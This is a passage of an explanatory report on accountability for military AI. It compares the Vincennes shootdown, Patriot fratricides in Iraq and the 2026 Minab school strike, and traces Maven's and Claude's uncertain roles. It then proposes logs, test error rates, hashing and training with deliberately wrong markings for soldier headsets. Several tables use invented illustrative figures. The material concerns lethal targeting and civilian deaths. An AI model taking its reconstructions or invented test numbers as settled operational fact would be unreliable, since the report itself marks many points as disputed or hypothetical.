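The Pentagon published a censored version of Fogarty's report about seven weeks after the shootdown. It left out that the Vincennes had been in Iranian waters. Admiral William Crowe, former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, confirmed this only in 1992, when Newsweek published its own investigation. Newsweek also attributed the shootdown to human error by overwhelmed personnel, according to O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). The head of US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, had recommended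 a letter of censure for the officer who coordinated the ship's air defence. The defence secretary decided against it, and nobody was punished. Rogers later received a medal for his time in command. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families, without admitting liability.

### Patriot batteries in Iraq

American Patriot batteries killed three allied airmen in the first two weeks of the 2003 Iraq war. Patriot tracks aircraft and missiles by radar, classifies them, and can fire at them automatically if its crew has chosen that setting. On 23 March a battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew. On 2 April the system shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot. Between these two incidents, an American F-16 pilot whose instruments warned of a hostile radar fired at a Patriot battery and hit its radar, but nobody was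 hurt.

A British board of inquiry, which published its findings on the Tornado in 2004, could explain most of what the Patriot system had done. Its software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, because the flight path met the criteria for one. Those criteria were broad because they covered many types of missile from around the world, not just those Iraq might have had. The battery had sent a coded signal asking the aircraft to identify itself and received no reply, and it had not loaded the codes for a second, simpler check. Much of its communications equipment was still in transit, so the crew could not easily ask anyone else. They had about a minute to decide, and their training had focused on generic threats rather than on recognising false alarms.

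The board could explain the classification because people had written the criteria and investigators could compare them with the aircraft's path. Investigators would have had no such list for a neural network that had learned to recognise missiles from examples. The board could not be sure why the Tornado had not replied, but thought that the aircraft's identification equipment had most likely lost power.

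The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war as a whole. It published a summary in January 2005, but the full report remained classified. The summary described a largely automatic system whose operators had learned to trust the software. This approach suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq there were few enemy missiles and many friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions in an area with some 60 Patriot units. If every mission had passed every unit, there would have been about 2.5 million encounters, so even a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal error per encounter would have produced two or three. The real number of encounters was lower, but the calculation shows why ordinary testing could easily miss such a fault.

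In the F/A-18 case, as Paul Scharre recounts it in *Army of None* (2018), the system displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist, possibly because several radars were interfering with one another. An officer ordered the crew to ready the launchers but did not yet intend to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready. A person was involved throughout but had not decided to shoot. Neither the British board nor the summary of the American review recommended punishing anyone, though the British board's job was to find causes, not to assign blame.

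### The Maven Smart System

The software in the most recent case is much more like the systems that could supply symbols to a headset. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, traces it to Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 partly because drones were recording more video than analysts could watch. The data company Palantir built the Maven Smart System, which puts information from many sources on one map. CENTCOM's version drew on 179 sources in 2024.

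Maven's image-recognition models look for possible targets in satellite and drone pictures and put yellow boxes around them. Another program ranks the aircraft or missiles that could attack a chosen target, taking account of distance, time and fuel. Language models search documents, summarise them and answer questions. At the start of the Iran war the language model was Anthropic's Claude. A user can select a target, choose a weapon, order the strike and watch its effects without leaving the system.

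A statement that Maven "recommended" a target is therefore ambiguous. It could mean that the software detected something in a new image, or that it gave high priority to a site that people had entered in a database years earlier. Only in the first case would the software have assessed what was there.

According to CSIS, Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours of the war. That averages one every 86 seconds, but staff had prepared many of the targets in advance and worked in parallel, so each review could have taken longer. The US military has sometimes acknowledged Maven's role in particular strikes. Airwars records that after attacks on more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria in February 2024, CENTCOM's chief technology officer said machine learning had helped identify the targets.

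### How a school stayed on the target list

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. There is still no final count of the dead. The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran counted 157, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). O'Connor gives 156, including 120 children. Iranian state media reported at least 175, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) in March, but 168 according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* in September.

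The school stood beside a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces, and had once belonged to it. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a Los Angeles Times report on how the old description survived. An intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool. The tool was not connected to the official database the military uses to develop targets, so the note never reached commanders. Others reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated its entry.

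The official database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual data entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old. That would date it to about 2019, the year of the analyst's note, so it may or may not have shown the changes the analyst saw.

*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes how such a site would normally get from a database to a strike. Analysts add it to a list that the military has compiled over decades. CENTCOM maintains the list, and military lawyers examine it. In the last 24 to 48 hours before an attack, reviewers recheck each target and can request a software comparison of old and new satellite images. A commander then decides whether to strike. New walls and a separate entrance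 were visible at Minab, but a reviewer who saw only the outdated information would have had little reason to request the comparison. It is unclear whether anyone did.

It is also unclear whether CENTCOM used target vetting, an optional procedure that checks the intelligence behind a target. One former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but the official was describing normal practice, not what happened.

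These checks could all have failed if the reviewers relied on the same outdated picture. Someone reading the file later would see several approvals, just as the soldier saw two confirmations in two copied symbols.

Some staff may have known about the general problem of outdated intelligence. CNN reported that senior commanders had ignored warnings about out-of-date intelligence on possible targets in Iran, for the sake of "expediency", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. ProPublica's investigation, reproduced in Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, reported that CENTCOM's team for anticipating civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and that the military restored only a handful of positions during the war. Civilian-harm specialists might have found the school with an internet search, but Bloomberg's sources said that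 they had not assessed the site, according to EconoTimes.

The public accounts disagree on what the military thought it was attacking. One early source told reporters that the target list described the building as a factory. Another mentioned an arms depot in the same area. Later accounts refer to a naval facility or a Guard Corps facility, which could be the same thing. According to The Jerusalem Post's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the UN mission found that the United States had relied on intelligence placing a senior Iranian commander there. That finding is compatible with the outdated entry, but investigators would then have to explain more than the 2019 note, because a report that a man is in a building can go out of date within an hour.

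### Was it an AI failure?

In March, most sources blamed people. Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, said analysts had missed changes in satellite images and public information about the school. They also said the military mainly used AI to find unknown or moving targets, whereas the Minab compound was a fixed site probably already on a list. The New York Times, as relayed by Futurism, similarly reported that CENTCOM officers had created the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data and that officials called the strike human error. However, investigators were still examining whether AI had played a part.

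Albergotti's sources added that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since it could have examined more images or searched the internet. That is a reasonable argument for using AI to check targets, but it doesn't show that Maven was not at fault, because the military had Maven and the school still stayed on the list. Even a system that could have found the school would not have helped if nobody used it to check.

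Bloomberg later obtained accounts from people involved in the internal review. According to EconoTimes's summary of those accounts, military records still listed the school as a Guard Corps facility, and Maven then included it among the sites it recommended attacking on the first day. The sources said that some CENTCOM personnel had trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Maven had also cut the time spent on lists of proposed targets from hours to minutes. Bloomberg did not report that the software had ordered or carried out the attack.

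These accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest. People created the false description and failed to correct it, and software may then have passed it on quickly to others who didn't question it. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, also links human error and software, reporting a preliminary CENTCOM assessment that the site had entered an AI-generated target list without adequate supervision, but calls AI's role unclear. The accounts mainly disagree about whether the site reached commanders through Maven's recommendation or would have reached them anyway from the older list.

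Bloomberg's account probably deserves more weight on this point because it came later and from people involved in the review. However, anonymous officials may have reasons to blame software rather than staff who could lose their jobs, and people close to military AI projects may have reasons to blame analysts. Even if Bloomberg is right, overreliance on Maven may not have decided the outcome, since staff using the same database without it might also have approved the school as a target. Investigators would need to know what a reviewer would have noticed with more time, much as they would need to know whether a soldier would have fired without the box.

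Claude's role is even less certain. The Decoder writes that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but Albergotti writes that it scanned and summarised documents for Maven. According to Amnesty International USA, Anthropic's chief executive said he didn't know whether or how the military had used the company's software to select targets in Iran. In October the retired general David Petraeus said he believed a person had made the final decision at Minab. That is very likely, since Maven leaves the decision to commanders, but it doesn't show what that person knew.

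### One inquiry in public, another in secret

Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had opened a formal investigation in March and put a general from outside CENTCOM in charge. CNN's sources, quoted by The Jerusalem Post, said investigators had submitted findings to CENTCOM in April. An official said the further delay was due to the need to trace mistakes going back years.

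The military had evidence almost immediately that missiles had struck the site of the school, a US official told the Associated Press for a reconstruction in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Within a week, staff had completed the first two stages of a standard damage assessment. As of early July, according to CNN, nobody had ordered the third stage, in which analysts normally combine all the available intelligence to work out what happened. One source said this stage could not take place alongside the independent investigation. Another said the Pentagon wanted to avoid a repeat of 2025, when an assessment of earlier strikes on Iran contradicted President Trump and the Defense Intelligence Agency's director lost his job.

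CNN's sources also said that CENTCOM had "locked down" the interviews with service members and allowed only a few officers to see them. This would have kept possible lessons from commanders who were still choosing targets in Iran.

Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). On 13 October Representative Jason Crow asked for a publication date. Two days later Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections on 3 November. The Pentagon had still published nothing as of 26 November, O'Connor reports. CENTCOM's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, has testified only that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. Trump said in June that "nobody" had purposefully attacked the school, citing an unpublished investigation.

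The UN mission published its own findings on 17 September. It concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, ruling out a stray missile or an attack on the neighbouring compound. That conclusion doesn't mean that anyone knew the building was a school. *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026) quotes the mission's finding that the United States had acted "with the requisite mental element of recklessness", meaning that it fired despite being aware of a substantial risk that the building was civilian. News accounts quote the mission as naming two war crimes, launching an indiscriminate attack and attacking a civilian object.

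The mission can establish where the missiles landed and that the building was recognisably a school. It is much harder to show what American officers knew without their records. The warnings CNN describes would be important evidence of recklessness if investigators could read them and learn who received them. The mission's standard of proof was "reasonable grounds to believe", which is well below what a criminal court requires. The White House and the State Department rejected the report, which is not legally binding. None of these accounts reports that anyone has been punished for the strike.

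The Pentagon has some legitimate reasons for secrecy. The war continues, and details of how Maven ranks targets or where its data come from could help Iran. The investigation might also lead to prosecutions. But the Vincennes report came out within seven weeks, while American ships were still in the Gulf, and the Defense Science Board described Patriot's main faults without releasing its classified analysis. The Pentagon could probably say whether anyone had vetted the school as a target without revealing anything useful to an enemy.

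### Changes at Central Command

CENTCOM changed its procedures before publication. It worked with the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir to make dozens of changes to Maven, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed in The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. The system can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. CENTCOM has also added more public information to its targeting process and strengthened its reviews of targets before a strike.

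Public information may be the most valuable of these additions because it is independent of the military's own records. A school's listing on a commercial map would have contradicted the database entry, which rechecking the entry could not have done. But Maven can't correct the official databases, so if it flags an old entry and an analyst removes that target from one list, the same error could still reach another system that uses the database.

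The public can't tell how well the new checks work, or whether they raise so many false alarms that analysts have begun to dismiss them. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk was failing to check the results afterwards, regardless of whether a person or a machine had made the decision. Without that review, the military can't know whether its tools are making mistakes more or less common.

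### Opacity, secrecy and missing records

| | Vincennes | Patriot | Minab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | Tapes of sensor data, and crew statements | Classification criteria, settings and crew statements | Database entries, the 2019 note and interviews; the state of Maven's logs is not public |
| Who saw it | Investigators; the public got a censored report | Investigators; the public got summaries | A few officers; the public has leaks and the UN report |
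| What stayed unexplained | Why the crew reported a descent | Why the Tornado did not identify itself; what caused the false missile track | What Maven contributed, and whether anyone vetted the target |
| Punishment | None | None recommended in the published findings | None reported |

Very little of what remains unexplained about these strikes is known to come from AI that nobody can understand. The Vincennes investigators understood the equipment well but had trouble understanding the people. The Patriot system classified the Tornado using written criteria. At Minab, anyone with access could have read the database entry and seen that it was false by comparing it with a recent photograph.

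The analyst's note is a less obvious failure of record-keeping, because the record existed. An archive can be good enough to explain a mistake and still do nothing to prevent it. Investigators found the note afterwards, when they had a reason to search for that building. The people choosing targets had no such reason, and the tool did not show them the note.

Maven's contribution could involve all three problems. If it sorted known sites by fixed rules, engineers could probably reconstruct the recommendation from the data and the software version. If a language model helped rank the sites, they might be able to reproduce the ranking without being able to explain the school's place in it. If nobody saved the model's input, they might not even be able to reproduce the ranking. A cleared engineer with full access could find out which of these is true, but outsiders can't while the findings remain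 secret.

The public can also mistake official secrecy for AI opacity, which may suit the people most responsible for a strike. If people believe that an inscrutable AI chose the school, they may not ask why commanders ignored warnings or why the military still relied on a database from the 1980s. Conversely, an army may say that its logs are classified when it never kept any.

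## What records, tests and training would make a decision easier to justify?

The soldier who shot the man with the pipe could have given investigators a better answer, but only if other people had made the headset keep a log, tested the headset at dusk, and let the soldier practise with incorrect boxes before the patrol. Rules or proposals already exist for much of this. There is far less evidence that these measures work, and very little of that evidence comes from headsets.

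### What a log should hold

REAIM's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain*, the blueprint from a 2024 international summit in Seoul, calls for relevant personnel to be able to "understand, explain, trace and trust" what military AI produces. Tracing an output requires records of both the system's development and its use. A US defence toolkit, Tradewind AI's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, asks developers whether they plan to document where their data came from and who labelled it, and to track each model version with its test results. With these records, an investigator could look up, for example, how version 4.2 of a detector had performed at dusk. The investigator would also need a log from the headset to find out what that version drew on one soldier's display at 18:52.

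A useful log would record each marking as the soldier saw it, including its wording, colour and position, and when it appeared and disappeared. It would also record the detector's score, the threshold, the software version, and the source and age of every report behind the marking. It should include detections that scored just below the threshold, because without them investigators could not explain why the headset failed to mark a gunman.

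The soldier's side of the log would record gaze, button presses and overrides, such as dismissing a box. Some of the equipment for this exists. IVAS had a radio link between the headset and the sight on the soldier's rifle, so a similar device could record when the rifle moved. DefenseScoop's *Anduril redesigns tech for Army’s Soldier Borne Mission Command program* (2026) reports that Anduril's new controller shows quick information after a short press and more detail after a long one, so a log could show whether the soldier had asked for the detail.

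In *The Future of Collaborative Human-Artificial Intelligence Decision-Making for Mission Planning*, Army researchers Kase, Hung and colleagues (2022) propose similar recording for wargames. They suggest tracking players' gaze and storing every decision that people and AI make, to study decision patterns and help the AI learn from soldiers. They don't discuss holding anyone to account. Wargame players would also have a supercomputer to store the data, while a patrol has to carry its own storage.

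### Ten seconds at the window

Suppose the headset had kept a log of the man with the pipe, and that the old drone report was behind the box.

| Seconds | Log entry |
|---|---|
| 0.0 | Software version 4.2, threshold 0.40, markings on |
| 2.1 | The window comes into view |
| 3.0 | The helmet's detector scores the figure 0.31 for "person with rifle"; no box |
| 4.4 | The soldier's rifle starts to rise |
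| 4.7 | The software links the figure to a drone report 40 minutes old and raises the score to 0.52 |
| 4.8 | A red box appears without the report's age; the headset saves a still image |
| 5.1 | The soldier's gaze enters the box and stays there for 0.8 seconds |
| 5.7 | The microphone picks up "rifle, top window" |
| 6.2 | The soldier fires |
| 10.0 | The box is still on display; the soldier has pressed no buttons |

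An investigator could learn from this that the helmet's own detector would not have marked the man. Its score of 0.31 was below the threshold, and the old report raised it above. That points towards the staff who left the report on the network and the engineers who let a report that old add 0.21 to a score. The still image would show whether the box was on the right window. The soldier could have pressed a button to check the report's age, but had only 1.4 seconds between the box appearing and the shot.

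The rifle started to rise 0.4 seconds before the box appeared, so the box can't have been the reason for raising it. The next day, the soldier might sincerely remember the box coming first. The log would correct that memory, much as the tapes from the USS Vincennes corrected the crew's memory of a descending aircraft. But the clocks have to agree closely. If the clock in the rifle sight were half a second slow, the rifle would have moved at 4.9 seconds, 0.1 seconds after the box appeared.

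The gaze entry would be the same whether the soldier was studying the object in the man's hands or staring at the red outline, because the box surrounds the man. The word "rifle" at 5.7 seconds might describe what the soldier saw, or what the box had led the soldier to see.

The log therefore can't show what the soldier believed. It also can't show whether the soldier would have fired if the box had never appeared, because soldiers raise their rifles far more often than they fire them. But an investigator could use it to decide what to ask the soldier and which parts of the answer to check.

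### How much a box is worth

A commander can have good reason to rely on a detector that nobody can explain if testers have measured its errors in the conditions the patrol will meet. The most important measurements are the share of gunmen it marks and the share of harmless people it marks. Dividing the first by the second shows how much a mark should change a soldier's belief that someone is a gunman.

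Suppose a figure has a 10% chance of being a gunman before any box appears, or odds of 1 to 9. In daylight, the detector marks 96% of gunmen and 2% of harmless people, so a gunman is 48 times as likely to get a box as a harmless person. A box therefore raises the odds to 48 to 9, or an 84% chance. The table shows the same calculation for other invented test results.

| Conditions | Gunmen marked | Harmless people marked | Ratio | Chance that a marked figure is a gunman |
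|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight, open ground, 50 metres | 96% | 2% | 48 | 84% |
| Dusk, village, 150 metres | 60% | 15% | 4 | 31% |
| Dusk, village, 150 metres, after a software update | 45% | 5% | 9 | 50% |

With these figures, a commander could tell the patrol to treat a box as strong evidence in daylight but only as a reason to look harder at dusk. If a box later turned out to be wrong, the commander could show investigators the test results behind that instruction without having to explain why the detector drew that box.

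The starting figure of 10% has to come from evidence that the detector didn't use. If the soldier is already suspicious because of the long object, and the detector is reacting to the same object, the calculation counts that evidence twice. Small tests also leave the error rate uncertain. If the 15% came from 6 false marks on 40 harmless people, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 30%, which would put the chance that a marked figure was a gunman anywhere from 53% down to 18%. A careful commander would plan for 18%.

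Test results also go out of date. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that AI models can be sensitive to small changes in input and depend on their training data in complex ways, and that developers change them quickly. This makes it harder to generalise from a particular test. A detector trained on photographs of men in summer clothes may do worse on men in long coats, and one that finds rifles carried across the chest may miss rifles slung behind the back.

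The last row of the table shows why an update can be dangerous even when it is an improvement. A box is now stronger evidence of a gunman, but the detector misses 55% of gunmen instead of 40%. Soldiers who had trained with the old version would be too confident that a window without a box has no gunman in it.

The Pentagon has had rules for much of this since December 2024. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) requires operational testers to use a separate set of test data that the developers never see, including examples unlike the training data. Testers must also consider the effects of compressing a model to run on different hardware, as engineers might do to fit it into a headset. Programme managers must define in advance which changes will trigger new tests once soldiers have the system. Testers must also assess whether users can recognise unexpected behaviour and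 react to it, which matters because technical measures of a system may not match how well it performs in operations, according to the think tank CNAS (2025).

The manual doesn't yet cover generative AI, because the test procedures aren't mature enough. It would apply to a detector that draws boxes, but not to a language model that summarises reports for the soldier. Anduril is already interested in using language models this way. Quay Barnett, who runs its work on soldiers' equipment, told DefenseScoop that a lot could be done with "frontier models being body worn".

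### What tests of military headsets have found

The fullest published test is the 2022 trial of the IVAS 1.0 headset at Fort Bragg, described in *Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)* by DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office. An infantry company carried out two 72-hour missions with the headset and one with its usual equipment. Soldiers also shot on three live-fire ranges with each set of equipment, by day and by night. The company was more successful in its missions without IVAS. On one of the three ranges, where soldiers moved and fired in pairs, they hit fewer targets and engaged them more slowly with IVAS than with their usual equipment.

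Three missions are too few to rule out other reasons for the difference, such as the order in which the company did them. Soldiers also said they disliked the headset partly because they couldn't tell friend from foe, a complaint that is especially relevant to justifying a shot. It's unclear from DOT&E's public summary whether the cause was the poor picture in low light, the narrow view or the markings.

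Long missions were important to this test because a twenty-minute demonstration could have missed most cases of discomfort. Of the soldiers who felt discomfort, more than 80% had symptoms within three hours, according to Stars and Stripes (2022).

Later tests added little evidence. DOT&E wrote in its 2023 report that it could not determine whether IVAS 1.0 was effective, because the version tested did not represent the one the Army would produce. The 2024 trials of version 1.2 were not meant to be operationally realistic, and the Army then cancelled the assessment that would have been. DOT&E's public reports do not include an error rate for IVAS markings, so a commander could not have used those reports to justify relying on a marking.

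The Army also bought the headsets before it had good results. The Pentagon authorised the purchase of up to 10,000 in December 2020, eighteen months before the Fort Bragg trial. In its *Audit of the Army’s Integrated Visual Augmentation System* (2022), the DoD Inspector General recommended that officials define clear measures of user acceptance before that trial. The Army asked for wording that would only require it to "explain" the measures. The auditors replied that officials also had to define specific, measurable requirements. They were right to insist, because an army that sets the standard after seeing the results can set it low enough for almost any product to pass. Officials should also decide how many false marks they will accept before testing begins.

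In August 2026, soldiers from the 75th Ranger Regiment tried Anduril's first-phase SBMC headsets at the company's test site in Seattle. DefenseScoop reports that the headsets still belonged to Anduril, which was waiting for the Army's permission to release quotations from the Rangers. Such comments may help with comfort and controls, but they can't replace error rates. Barnett said that the first-phase design wasn't right for night use. The second phase will have a digital night display with the same overlays as the daytime one, so the overlays will need new tests in the dark.

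Anduril plans to deliver 170 of these second-phase prototypes, with tests starting in late January or early February 2027. The Army could choose a design for production in fiscal 2028, which starts in October 2027. This leaves at least eight months to measure how often the markings are wrong.

It is less clear who will check the results. DOT&E has said it will report on SBMC. But in 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its civilian posts from 126 to 30, according to Military Times (2026). By February 2026 it was overseeing only 15 of about 110 programmes on the Pentagon's fast-track pathway, which the Army planned to use for SBMC. The office's staff warned that the armed services could use such pathways to avoid tests required by law. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise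 to oversee some programmes.

### Practising with wrong boxes

Telling soldiers that a headset makes mistakes probably isn't enough, since the students searching for toy blocks were warned of this and still followed the wrong arrow. Michael Hay, a research psychologist at the Army's leadership centre at Fort Leavenworth, argues in a Modern War Institute essay that units should practise with AI that is wrong, degraded or missing, just as they practise with a map and compass in case GPS fails.

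A simulator session with 15 wrong boxes would show a soldier as many errors as five months on patrol with a headset that errs once every ten days. The instructor could also point out which boxes were wrong, which soldiers may never find out on patrol. IVAS was meant to include a virtual trainer in which squads could repeat drills and review them immediately, and a similar trainer would suit this purpose.

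If a quarter of the boxes in training are wrong, soldiers may become too distrustful and ignore correct ones later. Instructors should tell them the measured error rates and place most of the mistakes where the tests found them, for example on distant figures at dusk. Hay also wants the Army to compare rested and sleep-deprived units, and to vary whether the AI gives confidence scores, ranked lists or colours. His essay is an argument for such experiments, and he acknowledges that nobody yet knows how strongly automation bias will affect Army units in combat.

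Soldiers could also form their own judgement before they see the AI's. The West Point cadets, who had to answer first, rarely changed their answers to follow wrong advice. A headset might at first draw a plain outline that means "look here", and add the word "hostile" only after the soldier presses a button. This would suit a sentry with time to watch a street much better than a patrol in an ambush. Measures that make people think first can also lead them to reject correct advice. There seems to be no published trial of this approach with soldiers and headsets.

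A brief spoken reason would take less time. Infantry squads already call out the direction, distance and description of a target. They could add one word, "seen" if the soldier has made out a weapon and "boxed" if the headset has marked one with a box. The microphone would record the reason before anyone knew the outcome, so hindsight couldn't change it. But the box might have influenced even a soldier who sincerely says "seen".

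Speaking aloud would also let comrades object. Hay describes NASA experiments that compared flight crews using electronic checklists with automated cues to crews using paper checklists. When the cues were wrong, the crews with electronic checklists followed them more often and talked less before deciding. A squad member who hears "boxed, top window" might be able to reply that the box is old. But in a firefight the soldier may shout nothing, and an investigator shouldn't treat that silence as a sign of guilt.

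An army could require a second source in the hardest conditions. The rule might be that at dusk, beyond 100 metres, and when nobody is shooting at the patrol, a soldier may not fire on the basis of a box alone. Another person or sensor must also have observed the figure within the last minute. A relayed copy of the first report would not count.

The second source also has to be good enough. At dusk, one box in the table raised the chance from 10% to 31%. A second, fully independent box with the same error rates would raise it to only 64% (odds of 16 to 9), so more than a third of the figures with two boxes would still be harmless. A better view from a comrade's position might help more than any number of similar detectors.

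Critics could object that soldiers will die while they wait for a second source. This objection is strong in an ambush, so the rule should not apply there, but it is weaker when the army itself created the hurry. Human Rights Watch argues in *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) that an attacker who uses AI to speed up its attacks can't then use lack of time as an excuse for skipping precautions. The argument concerns decision-support systems in general and applies most clearly to headquarters that choose when to strike. But it would also apply to a patrol whose commander had ordered it to clear marked houses at a pace that left no time to look.

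### The costs of recording soldiers

A log like the one in the table needs little storage. Ten short entries take up about 2 kilobytes, so a 72-hour mission at that rate would produce roughly 50 megabytes. Video at 5 megabits per second would produce about 160 gigabytes over the same period. A memory card can hold that much, but it would be hard to send over the patrol's radios. The headset could store everything until the patrol returns, or keep overwriting its video and save the last few minutes only when someone fires.

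Saving video only after shots would leave out the times when soldiers saw a wrong box and rightly held their fire. To measure how often soldiers catch errors, an army also needs a random sample of video from times when no one fired. Battery power may limit recording more than storage does. In 2021, DOT&E told the Army to work out how soldiers would charge enough batteries for a 72-hour mission with IVAS, and eye tracking and video would use more power.

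An enemy who captured a headset could learn where the patrol had been and what it had noticed. To reduce this danger, the headset could encrypt each entry with one key, while the key that decrypts it stays at headquarters. But this protects only the stored log, and only if the software is secure. Testers found that IVAS 1.0 had weaknesses to cyberattack and electronic warfare; the details are in a classified annex.

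Soldiers also have reason to worry about their own army, because a gaze record could show who was tired, who hesitated and who looked away. Kase and colleagues would use gaze data to teach AI which objects interest soldiers, but a commander could use the same data to decide whom to promote. If soldiers expect that, some will cover the sensor. An army could open identifiable logs only after a shooting or a complaint, delete the rest after a fixed period, and remove names from the sample it uses to measure errors.

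Self-incrimination is a more difficult problem. American military law forbids compelling soldiers to incriminate themselves, and a defence lawyer could argue that ordering them to state their reasons aloud does that. Military aviation handles a similar conflict by separating legal investigations from safety investigations, which can promise witnesses confidentiality. If armies did the same with spoken reasons, soldiers might be more candid, but a victim's family could lose the best evidence of why the soldier fired. Automatic entries are easier to defend and can also protect the soldier, as in the ten-second log, where they show that the display hid the report's age.

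Even a perfect log may never reach the family or the public. The public version of DOT&E's 2021 report left out its findings on whether soldiers with IVAS could distinguish the enemy from their own side. Those findings were in a restricted edition, along with what Janes called a limited insight into soldiers' feedback. Human Rights Watch wants states to be open about the role of AI in their use of force and to give victims accessible ways to seek redress. It also wants a moratorium on basing targeting decisions on AI until safeguards exist.

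Armies could let outsiders check logs without publishing them. After each patrol, the headset could calculate a hash, a short code computed from the log that would be different if anyone altered the file. The army could deposit the hash, which reveals nothing about the patrol, with a court or an inspector outside the chain of command. A judge with security clearance who later opened the log could then check that nobody had edited it since the deposit. An outside reviewer could also answer a few set questions in public, such as whether the headset showed a box and how old the report behind it was. But the family would still have to trust someone else's reading of the log, and the army could still refuse to hand it over.
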